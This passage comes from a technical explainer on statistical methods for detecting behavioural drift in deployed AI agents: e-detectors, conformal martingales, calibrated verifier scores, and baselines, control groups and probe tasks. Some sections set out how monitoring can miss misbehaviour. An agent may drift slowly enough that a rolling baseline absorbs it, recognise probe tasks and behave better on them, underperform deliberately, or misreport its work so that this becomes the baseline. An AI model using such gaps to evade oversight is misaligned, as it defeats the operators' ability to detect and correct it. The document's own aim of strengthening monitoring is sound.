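*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes an e-process as the wealth of someone who bets against a hypothesis, in this case that the agent is behaving normally. The bettor starts with one unit of money and reinvests all their wealth at each step. Under the terms of the bets, no strategy has an expected profit while behaviour is normal, so a large gain is evidence of abnormal behaviour.

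Suppose normal behaviour means that each session has at most a 2% chance of a flag, whatever happened in earlier sessions. Before each session the bettor chooses a stake λ, and the session then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(x − 0.02),

where x is 1 for a flagged session and 0 for a clean one. With a stake of 2.04, a flag multiplies wealth by 3 and a clean session multiplies it by 0.959. If the flag rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959, which is 1. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average.

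The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the earlier SPRT for a rise from 2% to 6%, since 0.06/0.02 is 3 and 0.94/0.98 is 0.959. Choosing a stake therefore amounts to guessing the size of the drift. When the bettor knows the distributions before and after the change, betting the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest. As with a CUSUM, a poor guess slows detection but doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee. Any stake from 0 to 50 is valid, although at 50 a single clean session reduces the bettor's wealth to zero.

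The bet makes weaker assumptions than the SPRT, which assumed independent sessions and a rate of exactly 2%. The bet allows the rate to vary from session to session, as long as it never exceeds 2% given the earlier sessions. Bets can also handle scores with an unknown distribution. If a suspicion score is never negative and averages at most 2, multiplying the wealth by half the score is a valid bet.

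### Looking at any time

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α under normal behaviour to at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, the operator raises the alarm only when the wealth reaches 100. In the flagged-session example, five flags within the first 26 sessions would be enough to reach that threshold.

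This limit covers the whole life of the process, so the operator can check the wealth after every session, stop early or continue past the planned end, for any reason. An ordinary significance test does not allow this, because each extra look is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

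Repeated looks also inflate false alarms in AI monitoring. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of detecting drift in an AI judge. On streams with no drift, a rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other. An e-process raised them about 3% of the time and detected the real drifts in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the drift. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms low after calibration but missed a subtle drift towards leniency.

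### From one bet to a detector

A single e-process, like an SPRT without a lower boundary, would be slow to detect a late change because the bettor has almost no money left by then. *E-detectors* solves this by giving the bettor one unit of money at every step to start a new game. The detector adds up the wealth from all the games. When every game uses the same bet, the total follows the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, with the bet's multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. Each step adds 1 to the total, then multiplies the result by the bet's multiplier.

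The table applies this rule to the ten scores from the opening example, with half the score as the multiplier. The agent's behaviour changes after step 4.

| Step | Score | Multiplier | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.40 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 1.80 | 24.3 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 36.7 |
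| 9 | 3.4 | 1.70 | 64.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 97.6 |

Raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α. Under normal behaviour no game makes an expected profit, so the expected total at the alarm is at most the expected amount invested. The bettor invests one unit per step, so the expected amount invested equals the expected number of steps to the alarm. Since the total at the alarm is at least 1/α, the expected number of steps must also be at least 1/α.

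For an ARL of at least 120, the operator sets the threshold at 120. The total is still below 120 after step 10, but another score of 3 would take it to 148 and raise the alarm at step 11. The original CUSUM, with an ARL of about 120, raised its alarm at step 9. That ARL was correct only because the ordinary scores followed a bell curve, while the e-detector's guarantee holds for any non-negative scores that average at most 2 given the past.

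Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, also limit the chance that detectors of this kind raise a false alarm within the first m steps, which an ARL guarantee alone does not do. That chance is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, an operator has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 sessions.

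An e-detector can also track the wealth of the richest single betting game instead of the total, much like a CUSUM. At the same threshold, this maximum never signals sooner than the total. *E-detectors* compares the two on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games. The total signalled an improvement in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back, and the maximum only in February 2016. An operator can lower the threshold for the maximum, but working out how far requires knowing the distribution of normal behaviour or having a large sample from it.

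The same construction works for other claims about normal behaviour, such as the claim that two agents' streams are independent, which is useful when looking for coordination.

### The price in delay

*E-detectors* shows that, for long ARLs, the worst average delay has the same form as Lorden's limit, log(1/α) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When many distributions count as normal, the divergence is measured from the closest of them.

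For the flagged sessions, with a threshold of 1,000 and a rise to 6%, the formula gives a delay of 6.9/0.0267, or about 258 sessions. The real delay is probably about half that, because many games that start near the change grow together. In a simulation where the rate rose from 50% to 60% and the target ARL was 500, a CUSUM given the new rate took 91 steps at worst, and a generalised likelihood ratio detector took 124. The e-detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, but its delays were competitive, and it was faster than the CUSUM when the change came late.

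Ignoring the shape of the distribution slows detection. In the ten-step example, the logarithm of the multiplier averages about 0.33 per step after the change, compared with 0.5 for the likelihood ratio. At high thresholds, the e-detector therefore takes about 50% more steps to detect the change than a detector that correctly assumes a bell curve.

A generous limit on normal behaviour can delay detection or prevent it. Suppose the usual flag rate is 1%, and the operator sets the limit at 2% to be safe. A rise to 6% then takes more than twice as long to detect as it would with a limit of 1%, and a rise from 1% to 2% never counts as a change. During a slow drift, evidence accumulates on average only after the rate passes the limit, much as a CUSUM tends to rise only once the drift exceeds its allowance.

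### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales don't need a limit on the average, because they use only the rank of each score. Each new score gets a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the method as gambling against the p-values being uniform (equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1). The p-values are uniform if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same scores is equally probable.

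One valid bet multiplies wealth by 0.5/√p. If the newest of 100 scores is the third highest, p is 0.03 and the multiplier is 2.9. A middle score gives a multiplier of 0.7, and the lowest score gives 0.5. The multiplier averages 1 when p-values are uniform.

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) traces the first use of this idea for change detection to 2005. The CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts forms both have an average run length (ARL) at least as high as their threshold, but *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) found that a close variant based on e-values can lose this guarantee.

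Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent's log. Daily rhythms and repeated attempts at a failed task both violate it, so the detector may raise false alarms. Weighted versions of the detector allow for some expected, harmless shifts.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing conformal tests can also take a long time to detect a change. Gradual drift is especially hard to detect quickly because the drifting scores join the set that new scores are compared with. If a drift begins at session 100, half of the scores used for comparison at session 200 come from after it began, so a high score looks less unusual.

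### Tests on an agent's verifier scores

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to individual agent runs, testing the hypothesis that a run will end in a correct answer. A verifier, a model that judges how well the run is going, scores each action. After each step, the method calculates the ratio of the probability of the scores so far in failed runs to their probability in successful runs. It estimates this ratio from a few hundred labelled runs.

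An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so Ville's threshold of 1/α may not keep the false-alarm rate within α. If estimation error raised the average multiplier per step on successful runs from 1 to 1.01, expected wealth after 100 steps would be 2.7 instead of 1. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on a separate set of successful runs. They record the highest ratio in each run and set the threshold near the top of these values, with a margin for sampling error. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, their settings require at least 116 successful runs.

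Across six datasets and three agents, the calibrated method kept false alarms within the chosen limit. The following results are for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a limit of 40%.

| Alarm rule | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
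| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The calibrated verifier score used much less of its false-alarm allowance than E-valuator, which probably explains part of the gap between them. A limit of 40% is far too high for routine monitoring. With a 30% limit on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run, while the other rules took at least 6.8.

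*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) independently compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score, and the results were less favourable. On mathematics problems, the simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, after about half the steps. The uncalibrated E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the calibrated E-valuator caught the most.

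This comparison measures delay only for the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches late failures looks slower. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors with a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those that used the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

E-valuator limits the chance of a false alarm in each run, so with a 5% limit, an agent that completes 1,000 successful runs a day could trigger 50 false alarms a day.

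### Letting the bettor choose what to measure

The methods above require the operator to choose a score in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* lets the bettor choose a new score at each step. The bettor guesses when the stream changed and trains a classifier to tell items before that point from items after it. The return on the bet is the classifier's output for the next item minus its average output for a calibration set of ordinary items. The bettor can use everything in the stream so far, but must choose the classifier before seeing the next item and without using the calibration set.

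One version of the bettor uses embeddings, and another uses yes-or-no questions about the text, proposed by a language model. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based bettor detected the change fastest, using questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor that compared reviews with a description of the true change was slower, apparently because the description matched the embeddings poorly.

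The researchers also monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. All the adaptive bettors detected the change much faster than the fixed monitors did. The embedding-based bettor did better than the question-based one this time, because the update changed the overall structure of the notes, but the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful for deciding what to do next.

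The theory guarantees the average run length (ARL) only as the calibration set grows without bound, and it assumes independent items. In the experiments, 30 calibration items were enough to keep the ARL at or above its target, but the changes were large and sudden. If half of ordinary items get a "yes" to some question, the share of "yes" answers among 30 calibration items is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so a slow drift of a few points would be hard to distinguish from calibration error.

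### Detecting a change without a baseline

Saha and Ramdas's detector does not need a description of normal behaviour in advance. It assumes only that, without a change, all the scores come from one unknown distribution in a broad class, such as all distributions on values between 0 and 1. The detector bets against each possible constant average and tracks the wealth from each bet separately. It raises an alarm only when the smallest total reaches the threshold, which means that no constant average can explain the whole stream.

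If the flag rate rises from 2% to 6%, the later sessions provide evidence against a constant 2% and the earlier ones against a constant 6%. The ARL is still at least as high as the threshold.

The simulations used Gaussian scores, a change after 500 steps and a threshold of 1,000. The detector took about 17 steps to find a shift of one standard deviation, while an earlier method based on repeated confidence sequences took 28. The detector was given the spread of the scores but not their average before or after the change. A CUSUM given the baseline takes about 10 steps at an ARL of 938, so doing without the baseline added about 7 steps. The simulations did not test gradual drift or shifts smaller than one standard deviation.

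An early change may leave too little ordinary behaviour for comparison. Suppose the detector has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, a stricter standard than an ARL. If the flag rate rises from 2% to 6% after only 50 sessions, the detector has at most a 24% chance of ever detecting the change, according to Saha and Ramdas's bound. An agent that misbehaves from its first week could therefore look consistent. The exact method also needs more computation per step as the log grows.

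### The assumptions that remain

Methods that learn normal behaviour from calibration data require data free of the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which looks for signs that a compromised server is leaking a model's weights, assumes that the server was known to be benign during calibration and that the prompt distribution, model, hardware and serving software stay the same during monitoring. Its guarantee covers only deviations that begin after calibration. If an operator calibrates on an agent that is already misreporting its work, the misreporting becomes part of the baseline.

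The guarantee also applies to the score, which may not match what the operator cares about. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a model can stop reasoning. The method limits the chance of stopping when the monitored signal has no systematic drift, but not the chance of stopping on a wrong answer. Similarly, an e-detector limits alarms only while the flag rate stays within a set bound, and harder tasks can push a well-behaved agent's flag rate above that bound.

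E-detectors don't require independent scores, but dependence can still break the guarantee. The limit has to hold at every step given the past, not just on average over the long run. Suppose 2% of sessions are flagged overall, but users often retry a flagged task, so the session after a flag has a 30% chance of being flagged too. With a stake of 2.04, the average multiplier for that session is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.959, or 1.57, so the bettor can expect a 57% profit even though nothing has changed.

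Saha and Ramdas describe a version for this pattern, in which the chance of a flag depends on whether the previous session was flagged. A simpler solution is to group a user's retries into one item and set the limit for the group.

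## Separating drift from ordinary distribution shift

An alarm from a CUSUM or an e-detector means the scores have probably left their baseline. The cause is often an ordinary distribution shift, such as a new model version or a new group of users, rather than misbehaviour. The operator can adjust the scores for such changes or update the baseline, but either correction can also hide real drift.

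### Harmless causes and the traces they leave

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists model updates, prompt changes, safety patches, new tools and new users among the causes of changed behaviour. It gives the example of a model that makes fewer things up but refuses more requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists feedback loops and changes to the document collections an agent searches. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), one symptom of an unannounced model update is a sudden change in production metrics without a corresponding change to the application.

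Most of the traces below follow from how each change works, not from measurements, so they are only first guesses.

| Cause | Likely trace |
|---|---|
| Model update | Many scores jump at once, for every kind of task and every agent on that model |
| New prompt or safety patch | A jump at a logged time, often with more refusals, only in agents with the new settings |
| New tool | Counts and surprise rise for tasks that use the tool and stay the same elsewhere |
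| New users | The wording and topics of requests change, while scores for existing users stay the same |
| Harder tasks | More steps, retries and admitted failures, with stable scores at each level of difficulty |
| Longer conversations | Scores change with the turn number and return to normal in a new session |
| Update to the monitoring model | Old logs get different scores when the operator runs them through the monitor again |

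*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outputs does not, from concept shift, in which that relationship changes. For an agent, covariate shift is a change in the mix of tasks, and concept shift is a change in behaviour on the same task. New users and harder tasks are mainly covariate shifts, while a model update and growing deception are both concept shifts. Adjusting for the mix of tasks therefore doesn't distinguish an update from misbehaviour.

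Timing is another clue, because an update usually causes a jump and gradual drift causes a ramp. But a ramp can also appear when a provider moves traffic to a new model a little at a time, or when new users arrive over several months.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline describes a reference period, such as an agent's first month, and stays the same afterwards. A rolling baseline keeps updating from recent scores.

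Suppose an agent's average score rises by 0.001 standard deviations per step. The rolling baseline is an exponentially weighted average with a weight of 0.01, so at each step it moves 1% of the way towards the latest score. The gap between the average score and the baseline grows until both rise at the same rate. At that point, 0.01 times the gap equals 0.001, so the gap settles at 0.1 standard deviations.

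| Steps since the drift began | Gap from frozen baseline | Gap from rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 0.10 |

A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 accumulates evidence on average only when the gap exceeds 0.5. The gap from the frozen baseline exceeds 0.5 after 500 steps, while the gap from the rolling baseline never does. With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM on the rolling baseline would still raise occasional alarms, but they would be weak evidence of drift, as in the earlier case where drift stops at a tenth of a standard deviation.

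In general, the gap settles at the drift per step divided by the weight. With this weight and allowance, only a drift faster than 0.005 per step is detectable. A weight of 0.001 would let the gap reach 0.5 after about 700 steps, but the baseline would also take about 700 steps to absorb half of any harmless change.

The frozen baseline, by contrast, causes more false alarms after a harmless change. If the change raises the average score by a quarter of a standard deviation, the time between false alarms falls from 938 steps to 142. If it raises the average by a full standard deviation, the detector gives a false alarm about every 10 steps until someone changes the baseline.

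A rolling baseline doesn't prevent the first of these alarms. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM reaches its threshold about 12 steps after a sudden rise of one standard deviation. The repeated alarms mostly stop about 70 steps after the rise, when the gap between the data and the baseline falls below the allowance. A rolling baseline therefore still raises alarms for sudden harmless changes while missing slow drift.

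A rolling baseline absorbs slow drift, which guidance for operators doesn't always mention. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The warning is sound, but the guidance leaves out the effect on slow drift. If a score arrives every hour and rises by 0.001 standard deviations each time, it moves by a full standard deviation in six weeks. The gap between the current score and a simple one-week average, however, settles at about 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.36 with a 30-day average.

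*MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, uses two rolling-window checks. Every four hours, a fast check compares the latest average score with the past 7 days and issues a warning if it has dropped by 1.5 points. A slow check compares the 7-day average with the 30-day average and issues a warning at a gap of 1 point. If both windows weight all days equally, a steady decline of d points per day produces a gap of about 11.5d in the slow check. The slow check therefore detects steady declines of about 2.6 points a month or more, while slower ones trigger neither check.

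*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), a paper on estimating regression models from streaming data, offers a compromise. It keeps a fast average and a slow one, and updates the slow one only while the two are close. A sustained drift then stops the baseline from updating, but only if it is fast enough to separate the averages. On the ramp of 0.001 per step, averages with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 would differ by only 0.09. Noise alone gives the fast average a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a margin small enough to catch this difference would also stop updates most of the time on a healthy agent.

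No updating rule solves the problem by itself, so the operator also needs information about why the scores moved. The procedures below are listed in a sensible order for adding them.

### Compare within the same kind of task

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of routine sessions and 6% of difficult ones, and a fifth of sessions are difficult. The overall flag rate is 2%. If half of the sessions become difficult, the rate rises to 3.5%, although the agent behaves as before in each kind of session. Comparing each session with others of the same kind removes this effect.

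Hospitals have the same problem when they treat sicker patients. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's predicted risk. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (2025) compares actual performance with that expected from the risk factors.

A detector designed to catch a doubling in the odds of a flag adds ln 2 − ln(1 + p) to its running sum when the monitor flags a session and subtracts ln(1 + p) when it does not, where p is the session's expected flag rate. A flag adds 0.68 in a routine session and 0.63 in a difficult one. An unflagged session subtracts 0.01 if it is routine and 0.06 if it is difficult. Because each session is scored against its own expected flag rate, a larger share of difficult sessions doesn't push the sum upwards while the agent behaves normally.

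The operator should classify tasks from the user's request, before the agent starts work. If the classification uses the number of steps or the final result, the agent's behaviour affects it. An agent that deliberately underperforms would make its tasks look harder, and the adjustment would remove the drift it was meant to expose. New kinds of task have no baseline, and rare kinds may take months to provide a reliable one. This procedure does not account for a model update that changes behaviour on every kind of task.

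### WATCH: tolerating a mild change in inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for changes in inputs without requiring the operator to define kinds of task. It extends conformal martingales, the betting detectors described earlier that rank each new score against past ones. A classifier learns how the new inputs differ from the old ones, and the method then gives more weight in the ranking to past scores from inputs that have become more common. If difficult tasks rise from 20% to 50% of the traffic, each old score from a difficult task gets a weight of 2.5, and each one from a routine task gets 0.625.

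A second detector looks only at the inputs. It decides when the weighting starts and helps to explain any alarm.

| Input detector | Weighted detector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a change | No alarm | Mild input shift that the weighting can handle |
| Signals a change | Alarm | Input shift too large for the weighting |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift: different outputs for the same inputs |

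In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 observations. The prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, so no alarm was needed. An ordinary conformal martingale raised one, but WATCH did not. On images, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness but did raise one at the most severe level.

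The weighting barely slowed the detection of harmful changes. In tests of concept shift on three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to raise an alarm, while a test that tracked the prediction error directly took 537 to 803. The difference was much smaller when the detectors instead had a guaranteed ARL of 20,000. The version of WATCH for that guarantee took 102 to 156 observations and the error-tracking detector took 111 to 193, with nearly equal delays on one dataset.

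These tests used tabular and image data, and Prinster and colleagues leave AI agents to future work. In 2026, after finding a gap in their main theorem, they added the assumption that a new observation may depend on which observations came before it, but not on their order. An agent's logs may violate this assumption, which fails when users retry a task immediately after it goes wrong.

An agent can also influence its own inputs. If it gradually chooses different subtasks or drives some users away, the weighting may treat the change as a harmless input shift. WATCH also treats any concept shift as a reason for an alarm, so its alarms don't distinguish a benign model update from deception.

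### Subtract a control group

Software engineers often test a new release, called a canary, on a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes comparing the canary with the remaining traffic as effectively an A/B test. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends comparing the canary with a control group of the same size that runs the existing version, starts at the same time and receives the same kind of traffic, rather than with the existing production system.

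To look for drift, the operator can run fresh copies of an agent on a random share of the same tasks. The copies use the same model, prompt and tools but have none of the memory the agent has built up. The monitored score is the agent's score minus the copies' average. A tool outage or a run of hard tasks affects both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out.

Subtracting the control group's mean score can also reduce noise. Suppose half of the variance in each agent's scores comes from causes they share, and the control group has 10 agents. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 1 for the original score, so a detector tuned to the same shift needs a little over half as many observations. If the agents share no causes of variation, the standard deviation rises slightly, to 1.05.

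The procedure fails when the control group drifts too. Drift that comes from the shared model or a shared memory cancels out completely, and so does coordination that spreads to the control agents through a common message board. Partial contamination causes long delays in detection. If the control group drifts at 80% of the agent's rate, an agent drifting by 0.001 per step appears to drift by only 0.0002, and the gap between them takes 2,500 steps instead of 500 to reach 0.5.

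An operator can reduce this risk by keeping control agents away from shared memory and messages and by restarting them often. These steps don't help when the cause is in the model, so the operator also needs to compare the control group's average with a frozen baseline.

### Replay a fixed set of probe tasks

The operator can give an agent the same probe tasks every day or week and compare its answers with those from the reference period. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the scores can't come from new users or harder work.

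The simplest probe only shows whether the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply, and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details. Monitoring an endpoint this way would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In separate tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

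This probe can show that a model update or infrastructure change happened around the time of an alarm, but not which of the two it was or whether it was harmful. Chauvin and colleagues used a rolling baseline, comparing each day's replies with the previous day's, so their rule could miss a series of small changes. They suggest trying a CUSUM. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

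Probes of behaviour need many more questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two small open models on whether they sought extra resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. He used 30 questions for each of the first two topics, with six wordings of every question. He asked everything twice to measure how much the results varied when the model had not changed. For resource-seeking, the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving that figure takes four times as many questions.

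Kaplan created drift by training the models on subtly harmful medical advice, and used models trained on correct advice as the control group. The control was needed because training on correct advice also weakened refusals. It lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B answering without reasoning first. Comparing the harmfully trained models only with the originals would have overstated how much the harmful advice weakened refusals.

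The probe's settings can also hide drift. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on resource-seeking fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which was within the noise, but by 30.4 points with reasoning off. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning on and off, which is especially important for operators whose agents sometimes run with less reasoning to save money.

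Probes fail when the agent recognises them and behaves better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did best. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, while Kaplan cites a study in which such remarks had little effect. Kaplan's own probes looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others.

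If an agent behaves normally whenever it recognises a probe, the measured drift shrinks by the share of probes it recognises. An agent that recognises 80% of the probes shows a fifth of its real drift. A test that can detect a drift of 3 points would then detect a real drift only once it reached 15 points. Restoring the original sensitivity would take 25 times as many questions.

One check is to count how often the model mentions being tested, in both probes and ordinary traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this and reports similar rates in both for most of its evaluations. It also notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the tests. Probes copied from real past tasks and sent through the usual channels are probably harder to recognise as tests.

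Probe scores are most useful when compared with live scores. If both jump together, the likely cause is a change to the model or its settings. If only the live scores move, the cause could be new users or harder tasks, but stable probe scores don't rule out a change in the agent. The agent may recognise the probes, or its drift may come from accumulated memory that was absent when the probes ran.

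### Re-baseline only at logged and reviewed changes

After a real change of model or tools, the old baseline no longer describes normal behaviour. A good compromise is to keep the baseline frozen until a logged change occurs, then replace it once a reviewer has checked the new behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes release checkpoints that block a model update until it passes safety and performance tests. If the provider allows it, the operator can pin the model version to choose when to run these tests.

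The operator should compare the agent's behaviour just before and just after the update, on the same tasks where possible. Otherwise, the new baseline will include drift from the preceding months as well as the effect of the update. The reviewer also has to check whether the new behaviour is acceptable, because any misbehaviour that begins with the update would otherwise become part of the baseline too.

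Frequent resets turn this procedure into a rolling baseline. If the operator resets the baseline every two weeks and an hourly score rises by 0.001 standard deviations each hour, the gap reaches only about 0.34 before each reset, below the allowance of 0.5. The operator can detect this drift by recording how far the agent has moved from the old baseline at each reset and adding up these movements. The total is reliable only if the baselines are accurate. If every average comes from 100 independent scores, the total after ten resets has a typical error of about 0.45 standard deviations, nearly as large as the allowance. With 1,000 scores for each average, the error falls to about 0.14.

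Undisclosed updates are missing from the log, but when a probe such as Chauvin and colleagues' detects one, the operator can add its date and start a review. Resetting the baseline merely because the scores have moved would remove the evidence of drift.

### Keep a slow frozen detector beside a fast adaptive one

A fast detector with a rolling baseline can find sudden changes and then adapt, while a slow detector with a frozen baseline looks for long-term movement. *Q-TRACE* (2026) combines the two to detect attacks on quantum communication links, whose equipment also drifts when there is no attack. The rolling baseline cancels any constant mismatch with the original calibration. The fast detector can miss an attack that develops over a longer period than its baseline covers, but the slow detector eventually catches it.

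*Q-TRACE* also explains that with a fixed reference, innocent drift accumulates in the long-term statistics, so the thresholds have to be higher, which makes real attacks harder to detect. For an agent, the frozen detector should therefore use the adjusted score from the first procedure, with a small allowance and a high threshold. Its baseline should change only after a review.

The frozen detector on live scores doesn't require the agent to be unable to recognise probes or the control group to be clean, so it is the best protection when either assumption is false. It still reacts to harmless changes that the adjustment doesn't cover, and it misses drift that was already present during the reference period.

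### Decline that starts at the first turn

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, found a case in which no healthy reference period exists. Three models worked through 100-turn dialogues that required tracking things such as budgets or warehouse stock, and every question had an exact answer. When the models could see the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

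Harder questions didn't explain the decline in accuracy. In dialogues whose questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% when the models were given the full history, but 82% to 86% when they were given a correct summary of the current state instead. The decline began before any detector had a stable period to learn from. In most set-ups, no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms within the 5% target, because the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour were deteriorating too.

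Comparing each turn with the same turn in other conversations would prevent alarms caused only by conversation length. But if every conversation deteriorates, the deterioration becomes part of the baseline. The baseline then has to come from elsewhere, such as a fresh copy of the model given a correct summary. The study recommends comparing answers with those from fresh queries of this kind, but did not test this as a detector.

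Some measures that can be computed without knowing the correct answers were also misleading. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated responses rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. A model that has settled on a wrong stock count can repeat the same wrong answer with consistent reasoning, so a monitor that treats consistency as a sign of good performance would miss this failure.

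The detection counts given earlier come from the dialogues with correct summaries. Those summaries removed the early collapse and left only the planned changes in difficulty. The table lists the counts for each model, based on 18 changing and 12 stable dialogues per model.

| Rule developed on GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on average accuracy: changes caught | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
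| Threshold on coherence: changes caught | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Threshold on coherence: stable dialogues flagged | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

On Llama, the coherence rule flagged 61% of changing dialogues and 50% of stable ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a dialogue was changing. The rule separated the two better on Gemma, but still flagged a quarter of the stable dialogues.

Poor transfer between models was one problem, and the CUSUM's late start was another. It used 20-turn averages and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but in some dialogues the first change came at turn 34. A later version compared individual scores with those from turns 1 to 30 and caught 14 of 18 changes on Llama and 15 of 18 on Gemma. It also flagged 3 of 12 stable dialogues on Llama, though it had flagged none on GPT-4o-mini. A threshold therefore needs to be recalibrated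 for each model, even when the score and the tasks stay the same.

These models are weak by late-2026 standards, and the tasks were narrow. Even the harder questions were too easy for Gemma 4 31B, a stronger open model, so newer agents may keep their accuracy for longer. The limit on evidence from a single conversation applies to any model. In simulations that began at 80% accuracy, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points for a detector to find the change within 33 turns at least 80% of the time. Pooling six conversations reduced the necessary drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

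## Watching many agents at once for coordination

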